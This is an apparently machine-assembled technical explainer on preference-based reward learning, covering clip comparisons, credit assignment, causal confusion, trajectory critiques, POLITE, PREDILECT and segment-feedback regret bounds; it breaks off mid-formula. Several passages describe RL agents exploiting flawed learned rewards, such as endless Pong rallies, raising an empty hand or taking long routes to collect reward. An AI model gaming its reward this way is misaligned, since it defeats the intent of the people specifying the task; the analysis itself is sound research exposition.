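# Highlights in reward learning: marking the parts of a trajectory that explain a preference, and whether it saves feedback

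## Learning a reward from comparisons of clips, and what highlights add

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, for a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A program fits a scoring function to these choices, and the agent trains to earn a high score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew out of it, played a large part in training the language models behind chatbots.

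A choice between two clips applies to whole clips, each perhaps fifty steps of movement, and doesn't show which steps decided it. Some researchers therefore collect or compute highlights, which mark the steps that mattered, hoping that an agent can learn as much from fewer judgements.

### The comparison loop

At each time step, an agent is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it goes through, and a segment, or clip, is a short run of consecutive state-action pairs from a trajectory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number called the reward after every step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward large. Here, a reward model supplies that number instead. It is a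 learned function, usually a neural network, that scores a state-action pair in place of the person's judgement.

Later work builds on the version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted and updated its policy using the reward model's current scores; a selection program cut pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and sent them to a person; and a training program refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds, or 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks. People could choose a clip or answer "tie" or "can't tell", and an average query took them three to five seconds.

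With 700 human answers per task, agents performed almost as well on simulated robot tasks as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers given in under an hour. People had to keep answering while the agent trained. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons from the start of training, agents in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Nine years later, *VaDar* (2026) still describes comparisons as the most popular way to learn a step-by-step reward from data when no true reward is available.

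### From a choice to a score for each step

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 rule for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Call the two clips $A$ and $B$, and let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's output for one step. The model adds up the scores in each clip, and the chance that a person prefers $A$ depends on the difference between the sums:

$$R_A=\sum_t \hat r(s^A_t,a^A_t),\qquad P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

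If two clips have equal reward sums, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A clip whose sum is higher by 1 has a probability of 0.73, and one whose sum is higher by 3 has a probability of 0.95. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\sum_{(A,B)}\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

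where $\mu_A=1$ and $\mu_B=0$ if the person chose $A$, the reverse if the person chose $B$, and both are one half for a tie.

### Every step gets the same push

Take a single comparison in which the person chose $A$, and write $P$ for $P(A\succ B)$. The loss is $-\log P$, or $\log(1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)})$, and its derivative with respect to $R_A$ is $-(1-P)$. Each step's score enters $R_A$ exactly once, with coefficient 1. So for every step $t$:

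$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^A_t,a^A_t)}=-(1-P),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^B_t,a^B_t)}=+(1-P)$$

Training moves scores against the gradient, so every step of the preferred clip gets an upward push of $1-P$ and every step of the rejected clip gets a downward push of the same size, regardless of $t$. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the size of the push but keeps it equal across steps.

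Suppose both clips have 50 steps and the reward model starts with equal sums, so $P=0.5$. The only reason for choosing clip $A$ is that the robot grasps a cup at step 31. Every step in $A$ gets a push of 0.5, so step 31 receives 2% of the total push of 25. If training could set each step's score freely and moved it by a tenth of the push, every step in $A$ would rise by 0.05 and every step in $B$ would fall by 0.05. The gap between the sums would then be 5, $P$ would be 0.993, and the next push would be only 0.007. The model would now predict the choice almost perfectly, but the score for step 31 would have risen no more than the score for any other step in $A$.

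Real reward models do better than this because they use one set of parameters for all steps instead of storing a separate number for each, so the rewards of similar steps rise and fall together. If the model treats the 49 ordinary steps in $A$ and the 50 in $B$ as alike, their pushes nearly cancel, leaving a net push of $-0.5$ on ordinary movement and $+0.5$ on grasping. This cancellation is how plain comparisons achieve credit assignment, which means working out which steps were responsible for the judgement of the whole clip. It fails when the clips also differ in some other way. Suppose the arm also moves fast throughout $A$ and slowly throughout $B$, and the model has one weight for "fast" and one for "grasp". The weight on "fast" collects a push from all 50 steps, 25 in total, while the weight on "grasp" collects only 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, the weight on "fast" therefore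 grows fifty times as much, even though the grasp was the reason for the preference.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed this symptom in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted a standard reward model's scores along clips of a robot closing a box and found them almost flat, far from the true reward. They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops separating two clips once the preferred one has the higher sum. Strictly, the push to separate them fades gradually and is still close to 0.5 at that point, but the arithmetic above leads to the same result.

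This problem shows up when the agent trains on the scores. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) fitted a per-step score to 500 comparisons on each of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that learned from the score of a whole 64-step clip succeeded 78% of the time, while policies that learned from the same function one step at a time succeeded 63% or 67% of the time, depending on the network. The result could equally support telling the learner which steps mattered or never relying on single-step scores. The second remedy takes no extra human effort, so highlights have to be judged against it. Taranovic and colleagues concede that their method gives every step in a clip the same weight and suits clips of fairly even quality. They expect per-step weights to work better when a clip mixes good and bad actions.

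Shortening the clips also narrows down which steps explain a preference, but this helps only up to a point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which used comparisons of full trajectories, attributes some of the noise in its results to credit assignment. At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. People also need a while to understand what is happening in a very short clip.

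### Several rewards behind one choice

A person prefers a clip in which a robot reaches, grips and lifts to one in which it reaches, slips and waits. Here are four reward functions that explain the choice equally well:

| Reward function | Reach | Grip | Lift | Slip | Wait | Sum of preferred clip | Sum of rejected clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping is good | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
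| Lifting is good | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Slipping is bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| A bit of everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is 3 in every row, so each function gives the observed choice a probability of 0.95 and has the same loss. But the agents trained on these functions would behave quite differently. One trained on the function in the second row could repeatedly raise an empty hand, and one trained on the third could stand still.

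More comparisons would separate these rows, for instance a clip with a grip and no lift against one with a lift and no grip. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons can in principle remove the ambiguity. If people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the learner has unlimited comparisons of fragments of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, then the choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. But the theorem depends heavily on both assumptions, and a few hundred answers about clips of one length are a long way from satisfying either.

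When clips have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's score raises both sums equally and leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can determine that constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can reverse a task. In a maze that ends at the goal, a reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry to the exit, while a reward of +1 per step makes it stay away from the exit for ever.

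### Causal confusion

A reward model can also fit the choices by rewarding a feature that only accompanies the preferred behaviour. This is called causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of it in reward learning, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, far more than a person would normally give. A simulated teacher, a program that chooses according to the task's true reward, gave the answers. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

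| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not the policy's training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one at the lips.

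Tien and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what makes the confusion worse. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly helped the reaching robot. Errors in the answers made the policies worse, even though the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. In the feeding task, leaving the food out of the reward model's input cut success from 97% to 4%. More data, larger networks and error-free answers did little for the itch task, which improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly signals a successful scratch. They suspect that the model learns simple correlations that last for the whole trajectory and so misses a cause that involves many variables at once.

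Marking the decisive moments would quite plausibly have helped in the itch task, since marks on the scratches would carry much of what the added input carried. It probably would not have helped in the feeding task, because the signed difference and the distance are both zero when the spoon reaches the mouth. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A robot arm should pick up a large box, and in every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. A choice carries at most one bit of information, and it cannot separate size from colour. A mark on the moment of picking up cannot separate them either, because it shows when the cause occurred but not which feature of that moment was the cause.

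### What a highlight is

A highlight is a step or stretch within a segment that a person or program has marked as carrying much of the information about a judgement. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) introduced the term to this literature, defining highlights as "state-action pairs that contain relatively high information" and offering them as a remedy for both poor credit assignment and causal confusion. On the evidence above, the claim about credit assignment is better supported than the one about causal confusion. Highlights in *PREDILECT* are positive or negative, so a person who prefers a clip as a whole can still object to one stretch of it. A choice between clips can't express that objection, and the plain loss would raise the predicted reward for that stretch along with the rest.

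Highlights do three different jobs in the systems that use them. In some systems, a person marks what mattered, for instance by outlining the good and bad stretches of a trajectory. In others, a program estimates which steps were probably responsible for the person's choice. If the program has only the choices to go on, it adds no new human information and can only guess how much each step mattered, and a wrong guess can do harm. Gao and colleagues also use expert demonstrations of the task and weight each step's importance by its similarity to them, which adds step-by-step information that the choices lack. In the third kind of system, a program points out important moments to the person before the person chooses. The training objective can stay unchanged, and any benefit has to come from better or quicker answers.

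A low reward may not be the right way to represent a step that a viewer marks as bad. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices fit a model based on regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available, better than they fit the sum of rewards within the clip. If a clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall it has yet to hit, a viewer would mark the speeding as a bad decision, even though the penalty for the crash would come after the clip ends.

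### Three ways to count feedback

Sample efficiency, or feedback efficiency, is how good a reward model or policy becomes for a given amount of human feedback. That amount can be measured in queries, marks or minutes of a person's time, and these measures can give different results even without highlights. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had people judge whole trajectories, yet used less than ten times as much human time. They also found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

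Highlights widen the gap between query counts and human time, because marking takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain choice takes 4 seconds, that marking the decisive moment takes another 8, and that highlights halve the number of queries from 700 to 350. Total human time still rises from 47 minutes to 70. With half the queries, highlights avoid adding time only if marking takes no longer than the choice itself. Counting marks is also useful because one query can carry no marks or several, so two methods with equal numbers of queries may require very different amounts of work.

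When a program infers the highlights from the choices alone, the person's task is unchanged, so fewer queries also take less of the person's time. If the program also needs demonstrations, the time spent giving them should be counted too. When a program shows highlights to the person, the time per answer may go up or down, so experimenters have to measure it. They can't do this with a simulated teacher, because a program that reads the true reward produces a choice or a mark almost instantly.

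## People marking good and bad stretches: trajectory critiques and POLITE

The most direct way to get highlights is to ask a person for them. Cui and Niekum designed a system that does this in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), several years before anyone in this literature used the word "highlight". The system shows a person one trajectory at a time, and the person divides it into stretches and labels each one good or bad. The person doesn't have to compare two trajectories, which often go wrong in different places and are then hard to rank as a whole.

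### From a mark to a belief about the reward

The system does inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from examples of good behaviour. It gives each candidate reward function a probability and revises these probabilities whenever a new label comes in. For that it needs to know how likely a label would be if a given candidate $R$ were the true reward. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the total future reward under $R$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Cui and Niekum set

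$$P(\text{good}\mid R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q_R(s,a')}},\qquad P(\text{bad}\mid R)=1-P(\text{good}\mid R)$$

where the sum runs over all actions available in the state and $\alpha$ expresses how far the program trusts the labels. "Good" therefore means that the agent had no better action in that state. It is a claim about a decision, and the reward at that moment may well be zero.

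Suppose the program considers two candidate rewards equally likely. At some step, the first gives the agent's action a 0.7 chance of being good and the second gives it a 0.1 chance. If the person marks the step good, the first candidate becomes seven times as likely as the second, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If the person marks it bad, the likelihoods are 0.3 and 0.9, and the first candidate's probability falls to 0.25.

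The method saves effort because a single boundary labels every step on either side of it. But the program multiplies the likelihoods of all those steps as if each were separate evidence. Five steps in one good stretch, each with the numbers above, would raise the odds from even to 16,807 to 1, even though the person may have made only one judgement about the whole stretch.

Real tasks have infinitely many candidate rewards, so the program works with a random sample. It changes a reward function slightly, solves the task again under the new version, and tends to keep versions that make the person's labels likely.

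### Choosing the next trajectory

The program also picks the trajectory that it expects to learn most from. For a single step, the expected information gain is

$$G(s,a)=P(\text{good})\,D(b_{\text{good}}\,\|\,b)+P(\text{bad})\,D(b_{\text{bad}}\,\|\,b)$$

Here $b$ is the current belief over rewards, $b_{\text{good}}$ and $b_{\text{bad}}$ are the beliefs that would follow each label, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The formula weights each divergence by the probability of its label, because a very surprising label would change the belief a great deal but is unlikely to be given. In the two-candidate example, the program assigns "good" a probability of 0.4, and the formula gives 0.30 bits. For a step on which both candidates agree, it gives 0 bits.

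Searching all trajectories for the best one is impractical for long queries, because with four actions, even eight steps allow 65,536 action sequences. Picking the most informative action at each step would take little computation, but the resulting trajectory could oscillate between two states, which people would struggle to judge. Cui and Niekum instead draw candidate rewards from the current belief, work out the best policy for each, and use those policies to generate the trajectories, so that each trajectory has one consistent aim. The program adds up the information gains along each trajectory, multiplying by a further 0.9 at each step, because the estimate for a late step depends on guesses about how the person will label the earlier ones.

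### Marks against demonstrations

Cui and Niekum tested the method in 8×8 grid worlds with random rewards and in a simulated task where a robot places an object relative to two others on a table. They ran each setting 100 times. A program that knew the optimal policy did all the marking. They compared the method with two others. In one, the program marked random trajectories. In the other, which Lopes and colleagues published in 2009, the expert demonstrated the best action in the states where that action was most uncertain.

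In the grid worlds, trajectories of eight steps needed two boundaries on average, so about two marks yielded eight labels. Per round of questions, critiques beat random trajectories by a large margin and slowly caught up with demonstrations. This is respectable because a demonstration identifies a right action, while a "bad" label only rules one out. In the hardest grid worlds, with 48 features, critiques also beat both other methods per unit of labelling effort. On the object task, critiques were ahead after five rounds even when compared per round, partly because some states had several equally good actions and the expert never demonstrated them all.

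Cui and Niekum count a boundary and a demonstration as one unit of effort each, and their result per unit depends on that. But to place two boundaries correctly, a person has to watch and judge all eight steps, which the count leaves out. Marking boundaries may still be easier than demonstrating, particularly for someone who doesn't know how to control the robot. The experiments can't show whether it is, because the simulated expert needed no time for either. Cui and Niekum planned a follow-up study with human users.

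They also corrupted up to 40% of the labels and found that a lower $\alpha$ improved learning at that noise level. People's errors would probably be less random. Someone who reacts late will place a boundary a few steps late, so all the wrong labels will fall around the moments that matter most.

The person also has to wait while the program chooses a trajectory. For every step of every candidate, the program draws new samples of reward functions, and each draw requires solving the task again. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared this method with a faster one that chooses trajectories by how badly the current policy might be performing. In 8×8 grid worlds with 48 features, the faster method learned less per trajectory but still beat random choice, and it took much less time to run. It could well be the better system for someone waiting at the screen.

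### POLITE: highlights on top of a choice

In *POLITE: Preferences Combined with Highlights in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Simon Holk, Daniel Marta and Iolanda Leite, a person gives a preference between trajectories and also highlights their positive and negative parts. Training uses the highlights in an auxiliary task, which Holk explains is meant to improve the representation it shares with the main task.

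An auxiliary task is something extra that a network learns to predict. The network's early layers turn a state and an action into a set of internal features, and two separate outputs read those features, one for the reward and one for the extra task. The general form of the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{choices}}+\lambda L_{\text{marks}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the marks count. A simple version of the second term would penalise the network for failing to predict which steps a person marked as positive or negative.

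The auxiliary term affects credit assignment indirectly. In the earlier example of the fast-moving arm that grasps a cup at step 31, the weight on "fast" grew fifty times as much as the weight on "grasp". Suppose that marks on the grasp lead the shared layers to represent grasping $c$ times as strongly as before. The update to the "grasp" weight then grows by a factor of $c$, and that weight is multiplied by a signal $c$ times as strong, so the effect on the score grows by $c^2$. For grasping to raise the score of step 31 as much as speed does, $c$ has to be about 7. The auxiliary term doesn't guarantee this, because the output that predicts the reward still learns only from the choices. But a careless or ambiguous mark does less damage than it would if it set the reward of a step directly.

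*Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Holk's 2025 doctoral thesis at KTH in Stockholm, separates methods that get more out of each preference without extra human effort from methods that ask people for more. Highlights belong to the second group, as do the written explanations that Holk and colleagues turn into highlights in *PREDILECT*. The first group includes a method from the same laboratory that makes new comparisons by interpolating between the two trajectories a person has already judged. It assumes that someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ would still prefer $A$ if the two were 10% more alike. Such methods are the natural comparison for highlights because they require no extra effort from the person. The thesis abstract and Holk's summary of POLITE give reasons for marking stretches but no success rates, query counts or times, so they don't show how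 much feedback it saves.

### A crash and the steering error before it

A person who marks a stretch as bad could mean that something bad happened there or that the agent made a bad decision there. The bad event and the bad decision often occur at different steps.

For example, a car on an icy road might steer the wrong way at step 2, slide at steps 3 and 4 whatever it does, and hit a barrier at step 5. The crash has a reward of −10 and everything else has 0, so a car that steers correctly gets 0 in total. $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward still attainable from state $s$. The advantage of an action, $A^*(s,a)$, is the best total attainable after taking it minus $V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In a predictable setting like this one, the regret model of preferences scores a clip by the sum of its actions' advantages.

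| | Step 1: drive on | Step 2: steer wrongly | Step 3: slide | Step 4: slide | Step 5: crash | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Best total still attainable | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | |
| Advantage of the action | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The reward and advantage rows have the same sum, so we can't distinguish the two readings from a choice between this clip and a safe drive, but we can from a mark. Suppose the viewer marks the crash as bad but doesn't notice the steering error.

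If the program treats the mark as a label for reward, the mark is correct. As the agent then practises with ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty for the crash lowers its estimate of future reward for the choice it made at step 2, and it learns to steer the other way. This takes more experience in the simulator but no more of the viewer's time.

If the program treats the mark as a judgment of the action at step 5, the mark is wrong, because the car had no better action by then. To measure the harm with Cui and Niekum's formula, suppose the car has two actions at every step, equally good except at step 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Compare the true reward with one that doesn't penalize crashing. Both give the "bad" label at step 5 a probability of 0.5, so that label doesn't help the program choose between them. But a critique labels the whole trajectory, so steps 1 to 4 count as good, including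 the wrong turn at step 2. The true reward gives the "good" label at step 2 a probability of 0.047, while the reward that ignores crashes gives it 0.5. The critique therefore raises the odds of the reward that ignores crashes, relative to the true reward, by a factor of about ten. With $\alpha=1$ the factor is about 11,000.

If the viewer could leave steps unmarked, the same mark would be useless to this program but harmless. Designers who want judgements about decisions therefore have good reason to let people leave most of the trajectory unmarked.

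The opposite mistake is milder. Suppose an experienced driver marks only the wrong turn, and the program stores this as a reward of −10 at step 2. The agent will avoid the turn, and it receives the penalty three steps earlier than it would from the crash. Knox, Adalgeirsson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study the corresponding error for choices between clips. They argue that if people choose by regret but the program interprets their choices as comparisons of total reward, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage, shown in the bottom row of the table.

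An agent can use that row as a reward here, because the best policy collects zero and every other policy collects less. Each entry equals the reward plus the change in $V^*$, which makes it a "shaped" reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the original but arrives sooner. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives some reason to expect a benefit. In grid-world tests, reward labels, action labels and a combination of the two all helped a Bayesian learner identify the task. When the learner could query only rewards, it did much worse if they were sparse, and shaping them helped.

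Marks on decisions have two drawbacks when a program treats them as reward. First, they apply only to the road where they were made. A reward model that penalises a particular turn has no basis for penalising the car when it brakes too late somewhere else, whereas a penalty for crashing would still apply. Second, positive marks reward good decisions too much, because even a perfect decision has an advantage of zero. If a program gives +1 for each step marked good, an agent can collect more reward by taking a long route full of sound decisions than by arriving.

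An interface could probably avoid much of this confusion by asking either "where did something bad happen?" or "where should it have acted differently?", and the training program could use the answers according to which question was asked. A general request to mark the good and bad parts invites both kinds of answer, possibly from the same person in the same clip.

### How much verdicts on shorter stretches should help

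*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of learning from feedback on parts of a trajectory, including good-or-bad verdicts. It divides each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and gives the agent feedback at the end of each one. The feedback depends on $x$, the sum of the true rewards in the segment. With binary feedback, the agent gets a thumbs-up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the second clip's score fixed at zero. With sum feedback, the agent receives $x$ plus noise.

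The theory measures learning by cumulative regret, the total reward that the agent's policies lose against the best policy over $K$ episodes. (The regret model of preferences scores a clip. Here the word describes the learner.) Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the results from small tasks, where the agent learns a separate reward for every state and action, to large ones where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the agent already knows how its actions change the state, the bounds are as follows, with $r_{\max}$ for the largest possible reward per step, $S$ and $A$ for the numbers of states and actions, and $c$ for an arbitrarily small positive constant:

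| Feedback on each segment | Separate reward for each state and action | Reward from $d$ features |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: no algorithm can beat | $\Omega\big(e^{(1/2-c)Hr_{\max}/m}\sqrt{SAmK}\big)$ | $\Omega\big(e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\,d\sqrt{mK}\big)$ |
| Binary: an algorithm achieves | $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$ times $\sqrt K$ and polynomial factors | the same form |
| Sum: no algorithm can beat | $\Omega\big(\sqrt{SAHK}\big)$ | $\Omega\big(d\sqrt{HK}\big)$ |
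| Sum: an algorithm achieves | $\tilde O\big(SA\sqrt{HK}\big)$ | $\tilde O\big(d\sqrt{HK}\big)$ |

$\Omega$ denotes a lower bound up to a constant factor, and $\tilde O$ denotes an upper bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The upper bounds for sum feedback omit terms that become negligible after many episodes. Having to learn how actions change the state adds polynomial terms but does not remove the exponential factor.

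Binary feedback therefore gains a lot from more segments, while sum feedback hardly gains. Over a long segment, rewards can add up to a large number, where the sigmoid curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ is nearly flat. A segment with a sum of 10 gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time and one with a sum of 9 gets it 99.988% of the time, so the agent can hardly tell them apart. For sums of 1 and 0.9, the chances are 73% and 71%. A noisy sum doesn't saturate like this. With sum feedback, more segments bring more observations, but each covers a shorter stretch and so reveals less about the episode's total, and the two effects cancel.

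Du and colleagues tested this using 100-step episodes, a maximum reward of 0.5 and 1 to 100 segments. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose under binary feedback, in a task with nine states and 30,000 episodes. Regret stayed almost level under sum feedback, in a smaller task with 1,000 episodes, and dipped slightly for large $m$.

But more segments also require more verdicts per episode. If a person can give only $N$ verdicts in total, the agent gets feedback on $K=N/m$ episodes. Substituting this into the lower limits for $d$ features gives an average loss per episode proportional to $m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$ for binary feedback and $\sqrt m$ for sum feedback. The table below applies this to the settings of Du and colleagues, and its entries are scaled so that the best in each column is 1.

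| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Binary, same number of episodes | Binary, same number of verdicts | Sum, same number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | over a billion | over a billion | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 28 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10 |

Because the limits ignore constant factors, the exact position of the best row means little, and the entries for a single segment show only that the agent learns practically nothing in any realistic number of episodes. The overall pattern is still informative. With thumbs-up feedback, splitting long trajectories into segments greatly reduces the number of verdicts needed, but splitting them into single steps uses more verdicts than necessary. If a person can give reliable numerical scores, scoring each trajectory once as a whole requires the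 least feedback.

The billionfold penalty doesn't apply to all comparisons, because a person's choice between two clips depends on the difference between their sums. Two long clips of similar quality can have a difference near zero, where the curve is steepest. But the same problem arises when one long clip is far better than the other, because almost everyone makes the same choice, which gives little information about how much better it is. The theory most strongly supports finer feedback where people judge trajectories one at a time, as in Cui and Niekum's system.

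### Equal divisions and chosen highlights

Liu and colleagues also let the program choose the number of segments and their boundaries after seeing each episode's trajectory. It then receives a binary verdict on each segment. They conclude that fitting the cuts to the trajectory improves the bound by no more than logarithmic factors, and that segments of equal length do best. The reason is again the flat part of the curve. Their bound contains the square root of a sum over segments, in which a segment of length $\ell$ contributes $e^{\ell r_{\max}}+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}+2$. With a maximum reward of 0.5, two segments of 10 steps contribute 301 in total, while segments of 18 and 2 steps contribute 8,110. After the square root, the uneven cut makes this part of the bound about five times as large.

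The result for free cuts doesn't count against highlights, even though highlights are nearly always uneven. First, it is an upper limit on one algorithm's regret under a standard method of proof, and a better algorithm or a sharper proof might still show a benefit. Second, and more importantly, the program in this theory makes its cuts without access to the true rewards. It can detect that a robot's hand has closed, but not whether the person cares. A person who highlights the closing of the hand does so because it matters, so the position of the highlight gives information about the reward.

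Counting the possible answers gives a rough idea of how much information the position of a marked stretch could carry. A 50-step clip contains 1,275 unbroken stretches, so marking one as good or bad allows 2,550 possible answers, or at most 11.3 bits. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to each of ten equal segments provides at most 10 bits and takes ten judgments, while choosing between two clips provides at most one bit. People's marks will carry far less than the maximum because boundaries are imprecise and a few moments in any clip are obvious ones to mark. The person also has to search for the stretch, whereas equal segments are divided in advance.

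A highlight also leaves the rest of the clip unrated. An unmarked step may be neutral, good but unremarkable, or bad in a way the viewer missed, like the steering error before the crash. In the segment theory, by contrast, every step belongs to a rated segment, and in Cui and Niekum's system every step is labeled good or bad. A program that learns from highlights therefore needs a rule for unmarked steps. If it treats them as having no reward, it mislabels every step whose importance the viewer overlooked, and if it leaves them unlabeled, it learns about them only from the viewer's choice between the clips.

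## Written reasons turned into highlights: PREDILECT

Most people can say why they liked one clip of a robot better than another, though few have ever divided a robot's trajectory into good and bad stretches. PREDILECT, which Holk and colleagues presented in March 2024, therefore lets a person type a sentence explaining their choice between two clips, and a program converts the sentence into highlights. Unlike in POLITE, the person only mentions some quality of the behaviour, such as its speed, and the program identifies which steps to mark.

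### From a sentence to a stretch of the clip

In the main example, a robot drives along a corridor towards a star while people walk around it. A person watches two clips and explains their preference for one by writing that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace".

The program inserts this sentence into a prompt for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The prompt describes the robot's task and lists three features (distance to goal, distance to human and speed). GPT-4 has to identify which features the sentence concerns and label each with a sentiment and a magnitude. The sentiment is positive if the person thought the robot behaved well on that feature, and negative otherwise. The magnitude is high or low, depending on the feature's value. For the sentence above, GPT-4 returned "positive, high" for distance to human and "positive, low"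 for speed. The remark about the wall had no effect of its own because the list had no feature for it.

The program then calculates every feature at every step of the preferred clip, using formulas the designers wrote beforehand. For each feature GPT-4 returned, it finds the stretch of $L$ steps where the feature is highest or lowest, depending on the magnitude label. The sentiment label determines whether that stretch is a positive or negative highlight.

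Here is an invented clip of ten steps, with $L=3$. (The real clips have 50 steps.)

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest human (m) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The robot is slowest on average over steps 5 to 7, so the program marks these steps as good for low speed. This choice is sensible because the robot is slowing down to pass someone. The average distance is greatest over steps 1 to 3, so the program marks those steps as good for distance. But the person was presumably thinking of step 6, when the robot was closest, and of how the robot in the other clip came even closer. A reward model could still learn from this highlight that distance is good, but it would learn it from steps where the robot had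 not yet met anyone and nobody was at risk.

Holk and colleagues define a highlight as part of the preferred clip. So if someone rejects a clip because the robot nearly ran into a person, the program can't mark the near miss, only a stretch of the preferred clip where the robot kept its distance.

GPT-4 can also label the same preference in two ways. A second participant praised the robot in almost the same words for keeping its distance and moving slowly, but GPT-4 labelled speed "negative, high" instead of "positive, low". Both pairs of labels favour a slower robot, but with "negative, high" the program would mark the fastest stretch of the clip as bad instead of marking the slowest stretch as good. In the invented clip, the fastest stretch is steps 1 to 3, which the program has already marked as good for distance. If both kinds of highlight have the same weight, the two marks cancel out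 and the explanation has no effect.

### The training objective and its signs

The reward model trains on the comparison loss from the standard method plus one term for each kind of highlight:

$$L=L_{\text{choices}}+\alpha_+L_++\alpha_-L_-$$

The weights $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ set how much the highlights count. Holk and colleagues print the two terms as

$$L_+=\mathbb E_{h^+}\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l\,\hat r(s_{j-l},a_{j-l})\Big],\qquad L_-=-\,\mathbb E_{h^-}\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l\,\hat r(s_{j-l},a_{j-l})\Big]$$

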